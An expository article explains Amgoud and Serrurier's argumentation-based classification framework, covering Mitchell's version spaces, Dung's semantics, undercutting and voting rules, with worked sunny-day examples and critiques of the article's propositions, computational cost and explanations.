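# Amgoud and Serrurier's argumentation-based classification and its explanations

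## What problem did Amgoud and Serrurier set out to solve?

Argumentation-based classification decides which class something belongs to by weighing arguments for the rival classes. In *Agents that argue and explain classifications*, Amgoud and Serrurier (2007) proposed a system that draws arguments from both past cases and general rules. The system uses a formal theory to determine which arguments to accept, and gives the user the class and the arguments for it.

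Leila Amgoud and Mathieu Serrurier both worked at IRIT, a computer science research institute in Toulouse. They wrote for researchers who study autonomous agents, programs that reason and act on their own and often interact with other programs. These researchers already used formal models of argument for negotiation, persuasion and decision making. An agent may also need to classify things, alone or in discussion with other agents. The standard classification methods had weaknesses, and a theory of conflicting arguments looked well suited to fixing them.

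### Classification from examples

In a classification problem, a program receives a set of training examples and has to predict the class of new cases. Each training example is a pair (x, c), where x describes a case and c is its given class. To make predictions, the program needs a hypothesis, a function h that assigns exactly one class to every possible case. Decision trees, sets of rules and neural networks can serve as hypotheses. A hypothesis is sound if it assigns every training example its given class.

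In one example, Amgoud and Serrurier consider whether a child may play with a friend after school. Four yes-or-no facts describe each afternoon: whether the child has finished the homework, whether the mother is in a good mood, whether the weather is nice, and whether the child has had a snack. Eight training examples record the answer on past afternoons. One decision tree that gets all eight right starts with the weather. If the weather is nice, the answer is yes if the homework is finished and no otherwise. If the weather is not nice, the answer is yes only if the child has had a snack and the mother is in a good mood. A tree that uses only homework and mood cannot get all eight right, because two of the afternoons match on both but have different answers.

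Usually many hypotheses are sound, and the common practice is to pick one. A learning program searches the possible hypotheses greedily, using a preference relation to choose the step that looks best. Often that relation is a score based on the share of training examples the hypothesis gets right, weighted by its complexity, such as the number of rules it contains. These scores usually place all hypotheses in a single ranking. Other preference relations compare hypotheses by their logical form, for example by whether one entails another, and leave some pairs unranked. Either way, the program applies the chosen hypothesis to every new case and discards the rest, so it gives no sign when an equally sound hypothesis would have classified a case differently.

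### Version spaces and the sunny-day data

An older idea was to keep every sound hypothesis. In 1982 the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell described the set of all such hypotheses, called the version space, as a tool for concept learning, which is classification with two classes, in or out of the concept. Amgoud and Serrurier borrow his example of an agent trying to learn the concept "sunny day". Three attributes describe a day (pressure, temperature and humidity), and each can be low, medium or high, so 27 different days are possible. The agent has four training examples.

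| Day | Pressure | Temperature | Humidity | Sunny? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | medium | high | no |
| 2 | medium | medium | low | yes |
| 3 | low | medium | medium | no |
| 4 | medium | high | medium | yes |

A hypothesis here lists the accepted values for each attribute. It classifies a day as sunny if all three of the day's values are accepted, and as not sunny otherwise.

Days 2 and 4 are sunny, so a sound hypothesis has to accept medium pressure, medium and high temperature, and low and medium humidity. Day 3 is not sunny, but its temperature and humidity are already accepted, so the hypothesis can exclude it only by rejecting low pressure. This also excludes day 1. The four examples do not determine whether to accept high pressure, low temperature or high humidity, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sound hypotheses.

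| Accepted pressure | Accepted temperature | Accepted humidity | Days classed as sunny, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium, high | any | any | 18 |
| medium, high | any | low, medium | 12 |
| medium, high | medium, high | any | 12 |
| medium, high | medium, high | low, medium | 8 |
| medium | any | any | 9 |
| medium | any | low, medium | 6 |
| medium | medium, high | any | 6 |
| medium | medium, high | low, medium | 4 |

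The number of sound hypotheses depends on what a hypothesis can express. If each list could hold only one value or all three, the only sound hypothesis left would be the one that requires medium pressure and allows any value for the other two attributes.

Mitchell ordered hypotheses by generality. One hypothesis is more general than another if it includes in the concept every case the other includes. The first row of the table is the most general sound hypothesis and the last row is the most specific. These bounds describe the whole version space, since any hypothesis between them in generality is also sound. But finding the bounds can take a lot of computation. Amgoud and Serrurier note that practical learning programs therefore tend to look for a single member of the version space. FOIL, for instance, works from general hypotheses towards specific ones, and PROGOL works in the opposite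 direction.

Apart from the computation involved, Amgoud and Serrurier name two difficulties with version spaces. One is that sound hypotheses can disagree about new cases. In the sunny-day example, all eight hypotheses agree that the nine days with low pressure are not sunny and that the four days accepted by the most specific hypothesis are. They disagree about the other 14 of the 27 days. For example, four hypotheses class a day with medium pressure, low temperature and low humidity as sunny and four do not. Nothing in the training examples breaks the tie, so the version space alone does not settle how to classify that day.

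The other difficulty is an inconsistent training set, in which equivalent cases have different classes. Suppose a fifth example has the same pressure, temperature and humidity as day 2 but is labelled "not sunny". A hypothesis can assign only one class to that description, so every hypothesis gets one of the two examples wrong. This single conflict leaves the version space empty, and the agent learns nothing, not even about low-pressure days, where the data are still consistent. Real data often contain errors of this kind.

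A version space can also be empty when the training set is consistent. Suppose the fifth example is instead a day with medium pressure, medium temperature and medium humidity, again labelled "not sunny". It contradicts none of the first four examples, but all eight hypotheses class that day as sunny, so none of them fits all five examples. The hypotheses are too simple to fit the data. A richer set would solve this problem, but no hypothesis can fit an inconsistent training set.

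### Dung's theory of argumentation

Amgoud and Serrurier wanted a method that would use all the hypotheses at once and still return an answer when hypotheses, or even training examples, conflict. They based it on the abstract theory of argumentation that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory is abstract because it leaves out what arguments are made of. It requires only a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which, and one can draw these as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

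The standard illustration concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. This gives two arguments:

- A: Nixon was a Quaker, so he was presumably a pacifist.
- B: Nixon was a Republican, so he presumably was no pacifist.

Arguments A and B attack each other. Dung asked which arguments a reasonable person could accept together, and his answer starts from two conditions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. The set {A} is conflict-free and defends A, because A attacks B, its only attacker. The same holds for {B}. The set {A, B} is not conflict-free.

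From these two conditions Dung builds several semantics, that is, rules for picking out the acceptable sets, which he calls extensions. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that a set S defends. A conflict-free set S is a complete extension if S = F(S), so that it contains everything it defends and nothing else. The Nixon example has three complete extensions: {A}, {B} and the empty set, which attacks nothing and so defends neither argument. The other semantics choose among the complete extensions:

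- The grounded extension is the smallest. There is always exactly one, and in the Nixon example it is the empty set.
- A preferred extension is one that no other complete extension contains. Here {A} and {B} are both preferred.
- A stable extension is a preferred extension that attacks every argument outside it. Both {A} and {B} pass this test too.

The grounded extension is thus the cautious choice, and with two evenly matched arguments it contains neither. In a finite system, one can build it by taking the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever they defend, and repeating until there is nothing new to add. Suppose we add a third argument, C, that Nixon had left the Quakers. C attacks A and nothing attacks C, so C goes in first. C also defends B, because it attacks A, the only attacker of B. The grounded extension becomes {B, C}, which is now also the only preferred extension.

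A preferred extension may not be stable. If argument A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, no single argument can defend itself and any two conflict. The only preferred extension is then the empty set, which attacks nothing, so there is no stable extension. In a graph without a cycle of odd length, every preferred extension is stable.

When there are several extensions, an argument is skeptically accepted if it belongs to all of them, credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one, and rejected if it belongs to none. Under the preferred semantics, both of the original Nixon arguments are credulously accepted, but neither is skeptically accepted.

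As in the Nixon case, the disputed days in the sunny-day example have sound hypotheses on both sides and no obvious winner. Amgoud and Serrurier treat each classification by a hypothesis or a training example as an argument, let arguments for different classes attack each other, and apply Dung's semantics to the result. They also prove that, for a consistent training set with two classes, one can recover Mitchell's version space from the accepted arguments.

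### From concept learning to classification

The work took about two years to reach its final form. According to Amgoud's publication list at IRIT, the series began with "An Argumentation Framework for Concept Learning", a joint paper with Serrurier at NMR 2006, a workshop on non-monotonic reasoning (reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion). Its title covers only the two-class problem. The next paper, *Arguing and Explaining Classifications* (Amgoud and Serrurier, 2007), dealt with classification in general. It was presented at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents, and a version also appeared in the proceedings of ArgMAS, a workshop on argumentation in multi-agent systems. The journal article revises the conference paper and extends it from seven pages to 23, with proofs in an appendix. It went online on 28 December 2007 but belongs to the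 2008 volume of *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, so people cite it under either year.

### Two contemporaries

Other researchers were combining argumentation and machine learning in the same years, and the article singles out two groups. One was Ivan Bratko's. In *Argument based machine learning*, Možina, Žabkar and Bratko (2007) let a human expert attach reasons to some of the training examples, and the learning program must find rules that fit those reasons. A forecaster might say that day 2 was sunny because the pressure was medium, and the program would look for a rule that covers day 2 and mentions medium pressure. The expert's arguments are given at the start to narrow the search, and the program produces an ordinary set of rules.

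Amgoud and Serrurier object that nothing guarantees that such arguments improve classification. The evidence from Bratko's group was encouraging but limited. Možina reported in his doctoral thesis that ABCN2, the group's argument-based version of a rule learner called CN2, performed better in every experiment. But each experiment took up experts' time, and there were too few for a valid statistical test. He also found that giving the program false arguments did not make the learned rules worse. The objection applies at least as strongly to the Toulouse framework, for which the 2008 article reports no experiments.

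The second group used argumentation at the end of the process. In *A Hybrid Approach to Pattern Classification Using Neural Networks and Defeasible Argumentation*, Gómez and Chesñevar (2004) first use a neural network to sort examples into clusters labelled positive or negative. Clusters can overlap, so a new case can fall into both a positive and a negative one. The usual remedy was to choose between them at random. Gómez and Chesñevar instead pass these cases to a logic program that contains the user's preferences, such as trusting the newer or smaller cluster, and weighs the arguments on each side.

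In their worked example, a new case falls into one positive cluster and two negative ones. The first argument for a positive label is that the case lies in the positive cluster. The counterargument is that it also lies in one of the negative clusters, and the reply is that the positive cluster is newer. But the other negative cluster lies wholly inside the positive one, and the preference for smaller clusters gives an argument that the case does not belong to the positive cluster at all. Nothing defeats this argument, so the argument for a positive label fails. The program then examines the negative label in the same way, and if neither label has a winning argument, it answers "undecided". When the clusters agree, the program keeps the network's answer without any argument.

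Amgoud and Serrurier describe their framework as, to the best of their knowledge, the first for classification that is "completely argumentation-based" and uses Dung's semantics. Both qualifications matter because Gómez and Chesñevar had already classified cases by argument, but only where a neural network left a conflict, and they used the rules of a logic programming language to decide which arguments win. The claim holds against the two groups that the article discusses, but Amgoud and Serrurier do not report a wider survey of earlier work to support it.

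## How does the framework argue its way to a class?

The framework takes as input a set of possible cases, a set of classes, some training examples, and a set of hypotheses with a preference relation over them. It then builds every argument these inputs allow, ranks the arguments by strength, finds the extensions, and determines the class of each case from the extensions.

### Building and ranking the arguments

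An argument is a triple (h, x, c) that gives a reason to put case x in class c. The reason can be a training example (x, c), in which case the triple is (∅, x, c). Otherwise the reason is a hypothesis h that assigns class c to x. Amgoud and Serrurier call h the support of the argument and the pair (x, c) its conclusion.

Each training example yields one argument, and each hypothesis yields one for every possible case, so the number of arguments grows quickly. In the sunny-day example, each of the three attributes can have any of seven non-empty lists of accepted values, which makes 343 hypotheses, plus one that accepts no day. With 27 possible days and four training examples, the system contains 344 × 27 + 4 = 9,292 arguments.

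A training example yields an argument only about its own case. When a case matches no training example, all the arguments about it come from hypotheses, and the training examples only affect which of those arguments survive.

The strength of an argument depends only on its support. An argument from a training example is stronger than any argument from a hypothesis, because Amgoud and Serrurier treat the training examples as the agent's only certain information, whereas a hypothesis may be wrong about any particular case. Between two arguments from hypotheses, the one with the better hypothesis is stronger. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, describe the same ranking as one of strong and weak arguments. An argument from a hypothesis is weak because it assumes that the hypothesis is accurate.

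The framework accepts any preference relation between hypotheses that is a partial preorder. Every hypothesis must be at least as good as itself, and if h1 is at least as good as h2 and h2 at least as good as h3, then h1 must be at least as good as h3. Some pairs may be left unranked, so the relation can be Mitchell's ordering by generality as well as a score for accuracy and simplicity. An argument is strictly preferred to another if it is at least as strong and the reverse does not hold. Training examples all have the same standing, so none is strictly preferred to another.

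### Rebutting, undercutting and defeat

One argument rebuts another if the two give equivalent cases different classes. Rebuttal is always mutual.

Undercutting attacks an argument's support, not its conclusion. An argument (∅, x, c) from a training example undercuts (h′, x′, c′) if h′ assigns x a class other than c. The cases x and x′ can be completely different, so a mistake about x counts against everything h′ implies about other cases.

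A day with low pressure, high temperature and high humidity is not among the four training examples for classing days as sunny or not sunny. A hypothesis that accepts every day with medium or high temperature classes this day as sunny, while one that accepts every day with medium or high pressure classes it as not sunny, so the two arguments rebut each other. The temperature hypothesis also classes days 1 and 3 as sunny, but the training examples label both "not sunny". The arguments from days 1 and 3 therefore undercut the argument for "sunny", even though neither is about the disputed day. The pressure hypothesis gets all four training examples right, so nothing undercuts its argument.

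Only training examples can undercut arguments. If hypotheses could too, a hypothesis might lose its arguments because it disagreed with another hypothesis that was wrong.

An attack of either kind counts as a defeat unless the attacked argument is strictly preferred to the attacker. An undercut always succeeds, because it comes from a training example and its target comes from a hypothesis. A rebuttal may succeed in one direction only:

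| Supports of the two arguments | Which rebuttals succeed |
|---|---|
| A training example and a hypothesis | Only the one from the training example |
| Two hypotheses, one better than the other | Only the one from the better hypothesis |
| Two hypotheses, equally good or unranked | Both |
| Two training examples | Both |

A common way of bringing preferences into Dung's theory was to ignore attacks on stronger arguments, but this can produce extensions whose members conflict. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, give a minimal example. Suppose a attacks b, b does not attack a, and b is stronger. The attack is then ignored, and {a, b} becomes an extension despite the conflict. In a logical knowledge base, this can lead to accepting both a statement and its negation. Amgoud and Vesic found that the method avoids this problem when all attacks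 are mutual.

In the classification framework, no extension can contain two conflicting arguments, because at least one always defeats the other. An undercut runs in only one direction, but it always comes from the stronger argument, so it always counts as a defeat. Rebuttals are mutual, and at most one of the two can fail. The framework then applies Dung's semantics as usual, with defeats in place of attacks.

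### Three cases and two hypotheses

Amgoud and Serrurier use a small example to show why the framework needs undercutting. It has three cases, x1, x2 and x3, and two classes, c1 and c2. The training examples put x1 in c1 and x2 in c2, but don't cover x3. The agent has two hypotheses, h1 and h2. The table gives the class each source assigns, with the resulting argument's name in parentheses.

| Case | Training example | h1 | h2 |
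|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | c1 (a1) | c1 (a3) | c2 (a6) |
| x2 | c2 (a2) | c2 (a4) | c2 (a7) |
| x3 | none | c1 (a5) | c2 (a8) |

For instance, a3 is the triple (h1, x1, c1). Hypothesis h1 is sound, but h2 puts every case in c2 and so misclassifies x1. Suppose for now that neither hypothesis ranks above the other.

Consider first what happens with rebuttals alone. The arguments about x2 all agree. On x1, a6 conflicts with a1 and a3. Since a1 comes from a training example, it defeats a6 without being open to defeat in return, and this also defends a3. On x3, a5 and a8 defeat each other, and no other argument bears on the dispute. This gives two preferred extensions:

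- {a1, a2, a3, a4, a5, a7}, which puts x3 in c1
- {a1, a2, a3, a4, a7, a8}, which puts x3 in c2

The class of x3 stays open, even though h2 has already failed on x1. That failure costs h2 only the argument a6.

Because h2 misclassifies x1, a1 undercuts all three arguments supported by h2, which are a6, a7 and a8. The argument a2 undercuts nothing, because both hypotheses classify x2 correctly. The grounded extension starts with a1, a2 and a4, which no argument defeats. It also includes a3, which a1 defends against a6, and a5, which a1 defends against a8. The result is {a1, a2, a3, a4, a5}. Since a1 defeats the other three arguments, this is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. This extension assigns x3 to c1.

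The article lists the surviving extension as {a1, a2, a3, a4, a5, a7}, but including a7 is a slip. Although a7 gives x2 its correct class, its support is h2, and by the article's definition a1 undercuts it along with the rest. The slip does not change any class, since a2 and a4 also put x2 in c2.

Undercutting also takes priority over the preference between hypotheses. Suppose the agent prefers simple hypotheses and so ranks h2, which gives every case the same class, above h1. With rebuttals alone, a8 would then defeat a5, a5 would not defeat a8, and the framework would assign x3 to class c2 based on a hypothesis that contradicts the data. With undercutting, a1 still defeats a8 and so defends a5, and the accepted set does not change.

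Undercutting cannot settle a disagreement between sound hypotheses. For example, a third hypothesis, h3, might agree with h1 on x1 and x2 but put x3 in c2, with no training example against it. In that case, x3 goes to c1 if the agent ranks h1 above h3, and to c2 if it ranks h3 above h1. If it ranks neither above the other, their arguments about x3 defeat each other and there are again two preferred extensions. When the training set is empty, undercutting cannot settle any dispute, because there are no examples to undercut with.

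### Reading a class off the extensions

When there are several extensions, the agent needs a rule for turning them into a class. Amgoud and Serrurier define four, which they call votes, and order them from cautious to adventurous:

- **Skeptical vote:** x gets class c if some single argument for putting x in c belongs to every extension.
- **Universal vote:** x gets class c if every extension contains an argument for putting x in c. It can be a different argument each time.
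- **Majority vote:** x gets class c if more extensions contain an argument for c than for any other class.
- **Credulous vote:** x gets class c if at least one extension contains an argument for putting x in c.

The majority vote picks the class supported by the most extensions, even if these are half or fewer of the total. With five extensions, a class supported by two wins if no other class is supported by more than one. If two classes tie for first place, the rule gives no answer. The credulous vote is the only one that can give a case more than one class.

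Any classification that passes one of these tests also passes the less cautious ones:

skeptical ⊆ universal ⊆ majority ⊆ credulous

A skeptical classification is also universal, because an argument that belongs to every extension supports its class in every extension. A universal classification also wins the majority vote, because no extension contains arguments for two different classes of the same case. If every extension supports c, none supports a rival. A class that wins the majority vote has the support of at least one extension, which is all the credulous vote requires.

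The four rules give the same answer when there is only one extension. The grounded semantics always produces a single extension, and x3 also had only one after undercutting removed h2. The choice of rule matters under the preferred and stable semantics, when arguments of equal standing defeat each other.

### A case with two labels

Another example in the article uses an inconsistent training set to show how the rules differ. There are two cases, x1 and x2, four classes, c1 to c4, and again two hypotheses. One training example puts x1 in c1 and another puts it in c2.

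| Case | Training examples | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | c1 (a1) and c2 (a2) | c1 (a3) | c2 (a5) |
| x2 | none | c1 (a4) | c1 (a6) |

The version space is empty here, as it is for any inconsistent training set. In the argumentation framework, a1 and a2 defeat each other because they have equal standing. a1 also defeats a5 and a6, since h2 disagrees with the first label, and a2 defeats a3 and a4, since h1 disagrees with the second. Each of the six arguments has at least one defeater, so the grounded extension is empty. The two preferred extensions, {a1, a3, a4} and {a2, a5, a6}, are both stable. Each contains the argument for one label and the arguments from the hypothesis that fits that label.

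Cocarascu and Toni (2016), in *Argumentation for Machine Learning*, work through the same example and get the same extensions. They assume the two hypotheses are equally good, and they leave the mutual rebuttal between a3 and a5 out of their list of defeats. These differences don't affect the extensions, which are the same whichever hypothesis ranks higher, because a1 already defeats a5 and a2 already defeats a3.

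| Rule | Class of x1 | Class of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | none | none |
| Universal | none | c1 |
| Majority | none (tie) | c1 |
| Credulous | c1 and c2 | c1 |

Both extensions put x2 in c1, but one does so through a4 and the other through a6. No argument belongs to both, so the skeptical vote gives no class. Amgoud and Serrurier introduced the universal vote for this situation, where the extensions give the same class for different reasons. For x1, the framework narrows four classes to two but cannot narrow them further.

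The result for x1 is more secure than the result for x2, because the training examples alone exclude c3 and c4 for x1. If some further hypothesis put x1 in c3, both a1 and a2 would defeat its argument, and no extension could defend it against both. The class of x2 depends on which hypotheses the agent has. If the agent had a hypothesis for each of the 16 ways to assign four classes to two cases, and ranked none above another, there would be eight preferred extensions, two for each possible class of x2. The credulous vote would then return all four classes for x2, and the other rules would return none.

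### Learning without a training stage

The methods of Bratko's group and of Gómez and Chesñevar both add argumentation to an ordinary learning program. In their survey, Cocarascu and Toni put the Toulouse framework in a category of its own, as the one approach that uses argumentation "instead of learning". Kakas and Michael, however, consider resolving the conflicts between the arguments to be in effect a process of learning, and the extension to be what the agent has learned.

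Both descriptions are fair. The procedure never searches for a hypothesis, since the agent has all of them from the start. Yet the training examples affect how new cases are classified. In the example with three cases, x3 goes to c1 only because of the training example for x1. Without it, both hypotheses would be sound and the class of x3 would be undecided.

Kakas and Michael also point out that an agent with only the arguments from training examples would be doing something close to case-based reasoning, which gives a new case the label of the most similar earlier one. That would require a measure of similarity, but the 2008 framework only defines when two cases are equivalent. Without hypotheses, it could not classify anything new.

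A single agent does all the arguing, with no turns or messages, although the article's title refers to agents in the plural. This agent holds all the training examples and hypotheses, builds the arguments for every class, and weighs them against each other. Amgoud and Serrurier leave persuasion dialogues between agents to future work. Ontañón and Plaza (2010), in *Multiagent Inductive Learning*, later built a system along these lines, in which two agents, each with its own data, exchange rules and counterexamples to improve the hypotheses each has learned.

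## What do its theorems establish, and where do they stop?

The main theorem in the article links the framework to Mitchell's version spaces. Amgoud and Serrurier prove, as their Proposition 17, that if the training set is consistent, the hypotheses behind the accepted arguments are exactly the sound ones:

Hyp(E) = Hyp(E₁) = … = Hyp(Eₙ) = V

Here E is the grounded extension, E₁ to Eₙ are the preferred or stable extensions, and V is the version space. Hyp(T) is the set of hypotheses that support at least one argument in T.

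### Why exactly the sound hypotheses survive

The proof has three steps.

1. Every extension contains all the training arguments. Only another training example with a conflicting label could defeat one of them, and a consistent training set has no such pair.
2. No unsound hypothesis survives. If h misclassifies a training case x, the argument from x undercuts every argument that h supports. The extension already contains the argument from x, so it has no room for any of them.
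3. Every sound hypothesis survives. Take a sound hypothesis h and any training example (x, c). No training example defeats the argument (h, x, c). Another hypothesis may rebut it by giving x a different class, but the training argument (∅, x, c) defeats that rebuttal. The extension therefore defends (h, x, c), and an extension contains whatever it defends.

The third step needs at least one training example, but the theorem as printed requires only a consistent training set, which can be empty. Suppose the training set is empty, there is only one possible case, and two equally ranked hypotheses disagree about it. Both hypotheses are trivially sound, so the version space contains both. But the grounded extension is empty, and each of the two preferred extensions contains only one hypothesis.

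The proof does not depend on the number of classes, although the theorem appears in the article's section on concept learning. It also does not depend on how the agent ranks the hypotheses. A ranking can change which arguments of a sound hypothesis survive, but it cannot remove the hypothesis altogether.

With two classes, the choice between preferred and stable semantics makes no difference either (Proposition 13). The proof relies on there being no odd cycles of defeats. The appendix covers only cycles of length three, but no cycle of any odd length can occur. No hypothesis can defeat a training example, so a cycle must consist entirely of rebuttals. Each rebuttal switches from one class to the other, so returning to the start takes an even number of them.

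### The bounds of the version space

Proposition 19 is meant to recover Mitchell's bounds, the most general and the most specific sound hypotheses. To recover them, Amgoud and Serrurier rank hypotheses by generality, so that a more general hypothesis gives stronger arguments. They define the upper bound as the hypotheses with an argument at least as strong as every argument in the grounded extension, and the lower bound as those with an argument strictly weaker than every argument in that extension.

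No hypothesis meets either condition as printed. The upper bound is empty because the grounded extension includes the training arguments, which are stronger than any argument from a hypothesis. The lower bound is empty because an argument would have to be strictly weaker than itself. The appendix words both conditions differently, but its versions also require each argument to pass an impossible comparison with itself.

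The repair is to compare only hypotheses, and to ask that no other be strictly better:

- The upper bound contains each h in Hyp(E) for which no member of Hyp(E) is strictly more general.
- The lower bound contains each h in Hyp(E) for which no member of Hyp(E) is strictly more specific.

Since Hyp(E) is the version space, these are Mitchell's bounds by definition. A hypothesis in the upper bound need not be more general than all the others. Suppose the weather agent had seen only days 1 and 2. It could exclude day 1 by rejecting low pressure or by rejecting high humidity. This gives two most general hypotheses, neither more general than the other.

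### Consistent answers

According to Proposition 14, no extension gives equivalent cases different classes, and neither do the universal and majority votes. The credulous vote has no such guarantee. The proof relies on the fact that when two arguments conflict, at least one defeats the other.

Systems that delete one-way attacks on stronger arguments can lose this property. *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2014) proposes reversing such an attack instead of deleting it. In the classification framework, reversing an attack would have the same effect as deleting it, because rebuttals are mutual and the reversed attack is already there.

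Mutual attacks are not always enough. Amgoud and Vesic point to knowledge bases such as {x, y, x → ¬y}, where any two statements are compatible but the three together are not. Classification avoids this problem because any inconsistent set of labels contains two that conflict directly.

The guarantee only rules out contradictory answers. Amgoud and Serrurier write that it "ensures that the model delivers sound results", but the answers can still be wrong. A single decision tree provides the same guarantee, since it gives each case one class.

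### What the sunny-day data leave open

The classes for the sunny-day example follow from the definitions, though Amgoud and Serrurier do not work them out. The eight sound hypotheses agree on 13 of the 27 possible days and disagree on the other 14. If all hypotheses rank equally, the grounded extension contains the four training arguments and the eight hypotheses' arguments about the 13 agreed days, 108 arguments in all. It contains no arguments about the disputed days.

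On each of the 14 disputed days, the arguments for "sunny" and "not sunny" defeat each other, and a preferred extension can take either side. The choices are independent, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 preferred extensions. For any disputed day, half of them support "sunny" and half support "not sunny", so the majority vote is always tied and adds nothing to what the version space gave.

Counting hypotheses would do better. The hypotheses split four to four on eight of the disputed days, but six of the eight support "not sunny" on five days, and seven do on one day. The framework loses this information because, by Proposition 18, an extension that contains one argument for putting a case in a class also contains the arguments of all other sound hypotheses for the same conclusion. Each extension therefore counts once for its class, however many hypotheses support that class.

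Only eight of the 16,384 extensions match the classifications of a single sound hypothesis. For example, all eight sound hypotheses treat medium and high temperature alike, but an extension can classify a high-pressure, low-humidity day as sunny if the temperature is high and not sunny if it is medium.

### The preference does the inductive work

The results change once the agent prefers some hypotheses to others. The table gives the outcome for four rankings of the same hypotheses, using the same training examples.

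| Ranking | Days sunny | Days not sunny | Days undecided | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4 | 9 | 14 | 16,384 |
| More general is better | 18 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| More specific is better | 4 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Fewer restricted attributes is better | 9 | 9 | 9 | 512 |

Under the generality order, all 14 disputed days are classified as sunny. The most general sound hypothesis accepts every day with medium or high pressure, and no other sound hypothesis can defeat its arguments. Some unsound hypotheses can, but the training examples defeat them. If the agent reverses the order, the most specific sound hypothesis prevails in the same way, and all 14 days are classified as not sunny.

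Mitchell used generality to organise the version space, but generality is no reason to think a hypothesis more likely to be right. Using the same order to measure strength biases the framework towards including cases, so a disputed case may stay undecided but can never be classified as "not sunny".

When the data are consistent and one sound hypothesis outranks all the others, the framework gives every case the class that this hypothesis assigns. The agent could have picked that hypothesis at the start and obtained the same classes, though without the arguments. This limits the advantage Amgoud and Serrurier see in classifying with all the hypotheses instead of one.

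A learner needs some such bias to generalise beyond its training data. The textbook section *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, from *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, distinguishes a language bias, which restricts the hypotheses a learner may consider, from a preference bias, which favours some of them over others. In the sunny-day example, the language bias determines the classes of nine days that the agent has not seen, and the classes of the other 14 depend on the preference. If the agent allowed every division of the 27 days into two classes and ranked them all equally, it could classify only the four training days.

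Ontañón, Dellunde and colleagues (2012) later made this role explicit. In *A defeasible reasoning model of inductive concept learning from examples and communication*, they model concept learning as reasoning whose conclusions new information can overturn, and use a preference relation to characterise the bias of a learning algorithm.

### Contradictory labels and wrong labels

Amgoud and Serrurier present the ability to handle inconsistent training data as an advantage over the standard approach. Version spaces do fail on such data, but the article also describes the common practice of scoring hypotheses by accuracy and complexity, which lets a learner accept a hypothesis with a few errors.

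How well the framework handles errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose again that a fifth example has the same description as day 2 but the label "not sunny". The two examples defeat each other, so each preferred extension keeps one of them, along with the other three examples and the hypotheses that fit the examples it keeps. Eight hypotheses fit if the extension keeps the "sunny" example, and 40 fit if it keeps the "not sunny" one.

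With all hypotheses ranked equally, the universal vote now classifies four days: the three uncontested training examples and one new day, which has low pressure, medium temperature and low humidity. The majority vote classifies 14 days, including all nine with low pressure, and either result is better than an empty version space.

The majority vote also picks a label for day 2, but for a poor reason. One training example supports each label. Keeping "sunny" leaves 14 days in dispute and so produces 2¹⁴ = 16,384 extensions, while keeping "not sunny" leaves 21 days in dispute and produces 2²¹ = 2,097,152. "Not sunny" wins by 128 to 1 because it leaves more days in dispute.

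A wrong label does more damage when no other example contradicts it. Suppose the fifth example is instead a day with medium pressure, temperature and humidity, wrongly labelled "not sunny". The training set is consistent, so all five training arguments are accepted. But no hypothesis fits all five examples, so every hypothesis has all its arguments rejected. The only extension consists of the five training arguments, and the other 22 days get no class under any voting rule. Proposition 17 guarantees this outcome, since no hypothesis supports an accepted argument when the version space is empty.

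Oddly, it would help if the agent recorded the same day again with the correct label, even though this would contradict the first record. The two labels would defeat each other, the eight original hypotheses would return in all but one of 16,385 preferred extensions, and the majority vote would again classify 13 days.

The weakness comes from undercutting, which treats a hypothesis with one mistake the same as one with many. With a thousand consistent training examples, a hypothesis that gets 999 right loses all its arguments, just like one that gets none right. Ranking hypotheses by accuracy does not help, because those with any errors are already eliminated and the rest all have perfect accuracy on the training set.

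### Computational cost and missing tests

Even the small sunny-day example has 986,256 defeats between its 9,292 arguments if all 344 hypotheses rank equally. With ten three-valued attributes instead of three, it would have about 17 trillion arguments. The article also guarantees the step-by-step construction of the grounded extension only when the sets of cases and hypotheses are finite. Neural networks, which it lists among the possible hypotheses, usually have continuous weights, so there are infinitely many possible networks.

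Amgoud and Serrurier recognise the problem and call a test of tractability the "first urgent extension" of their work. They planned to try proof procedures that check whether a given argument belongs to the grounded extension without computing the whole extension. An agent might then classify a case without going through every hypothesis. They intended to start with a procedure Amgoud had developed with Cayrol and compare it with existing algorithms.

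When the data are consistent and the hypotheses are equally ranked, there is a simpler method. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* shows that most operations on a version space can run directly on the training data if there is an efficient way to check whether any hypothesis fits a given set of examples. To classify a new day, the agent can add it to the training set as "sunny" and check whether any hypothesis fits, then do the same with "not sunny". If only one label leaves a sound hypothesis, the agent assigns that label, and if both do, the day is disputed.

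In the sunny-day example, each check needs only one hypothesis. The agent lists the attribute values found on the days labelled "sunny" and tests whether the resulting hypothesis excludes every day labelled "not sunny". Two such checks give the same class as the graph of 9,292 arguments, but they do not produce the arguments.

The article reports no experiment, accuracy figure or running time. Cocarascu and Toni cite a test in which the method of Bratko's group raised accuracy on a zoology data set from 94.51% to 96.75%. Anyone running a comparable test of Amgoud and Serrurier's framework would first have to choose a set of hypotheses and a preference between them, and the framework's accuracy would depend heavily on both choices.

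## How far did it anticipate later work on explaining AI through arguments?

The 2008 framework gives the user a class, the accepted arguments for it and the rejected arguments for other classes, whereas an ordinary classifier would return only the class. In the example with three cases, the user learns that x3 is in c1 because h1 puts it there, and that the rival hypothesis h2 failed on x1.

Amgoud and Serrurier write that the user gets these reasons "in a form that is easy to grasp". But they do not define an explanation or say which arguments to show, and they did not test any explanations on people. Even the sunny-day example gives the user a lot to read. For a day with low pressure, high temperature and high humidity, each of the 344 hypotheses supplies one argument, 280 for "not sunny" and 64 for "sunny". The framework accepts eight, all for "not sunny", and rejects the rest. The eight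 accepted arguments rest on different hypotheses, all of which exclude low pressure. "The pressure is low" would be a good one-line explanation, but the framework has no step that extracts it.

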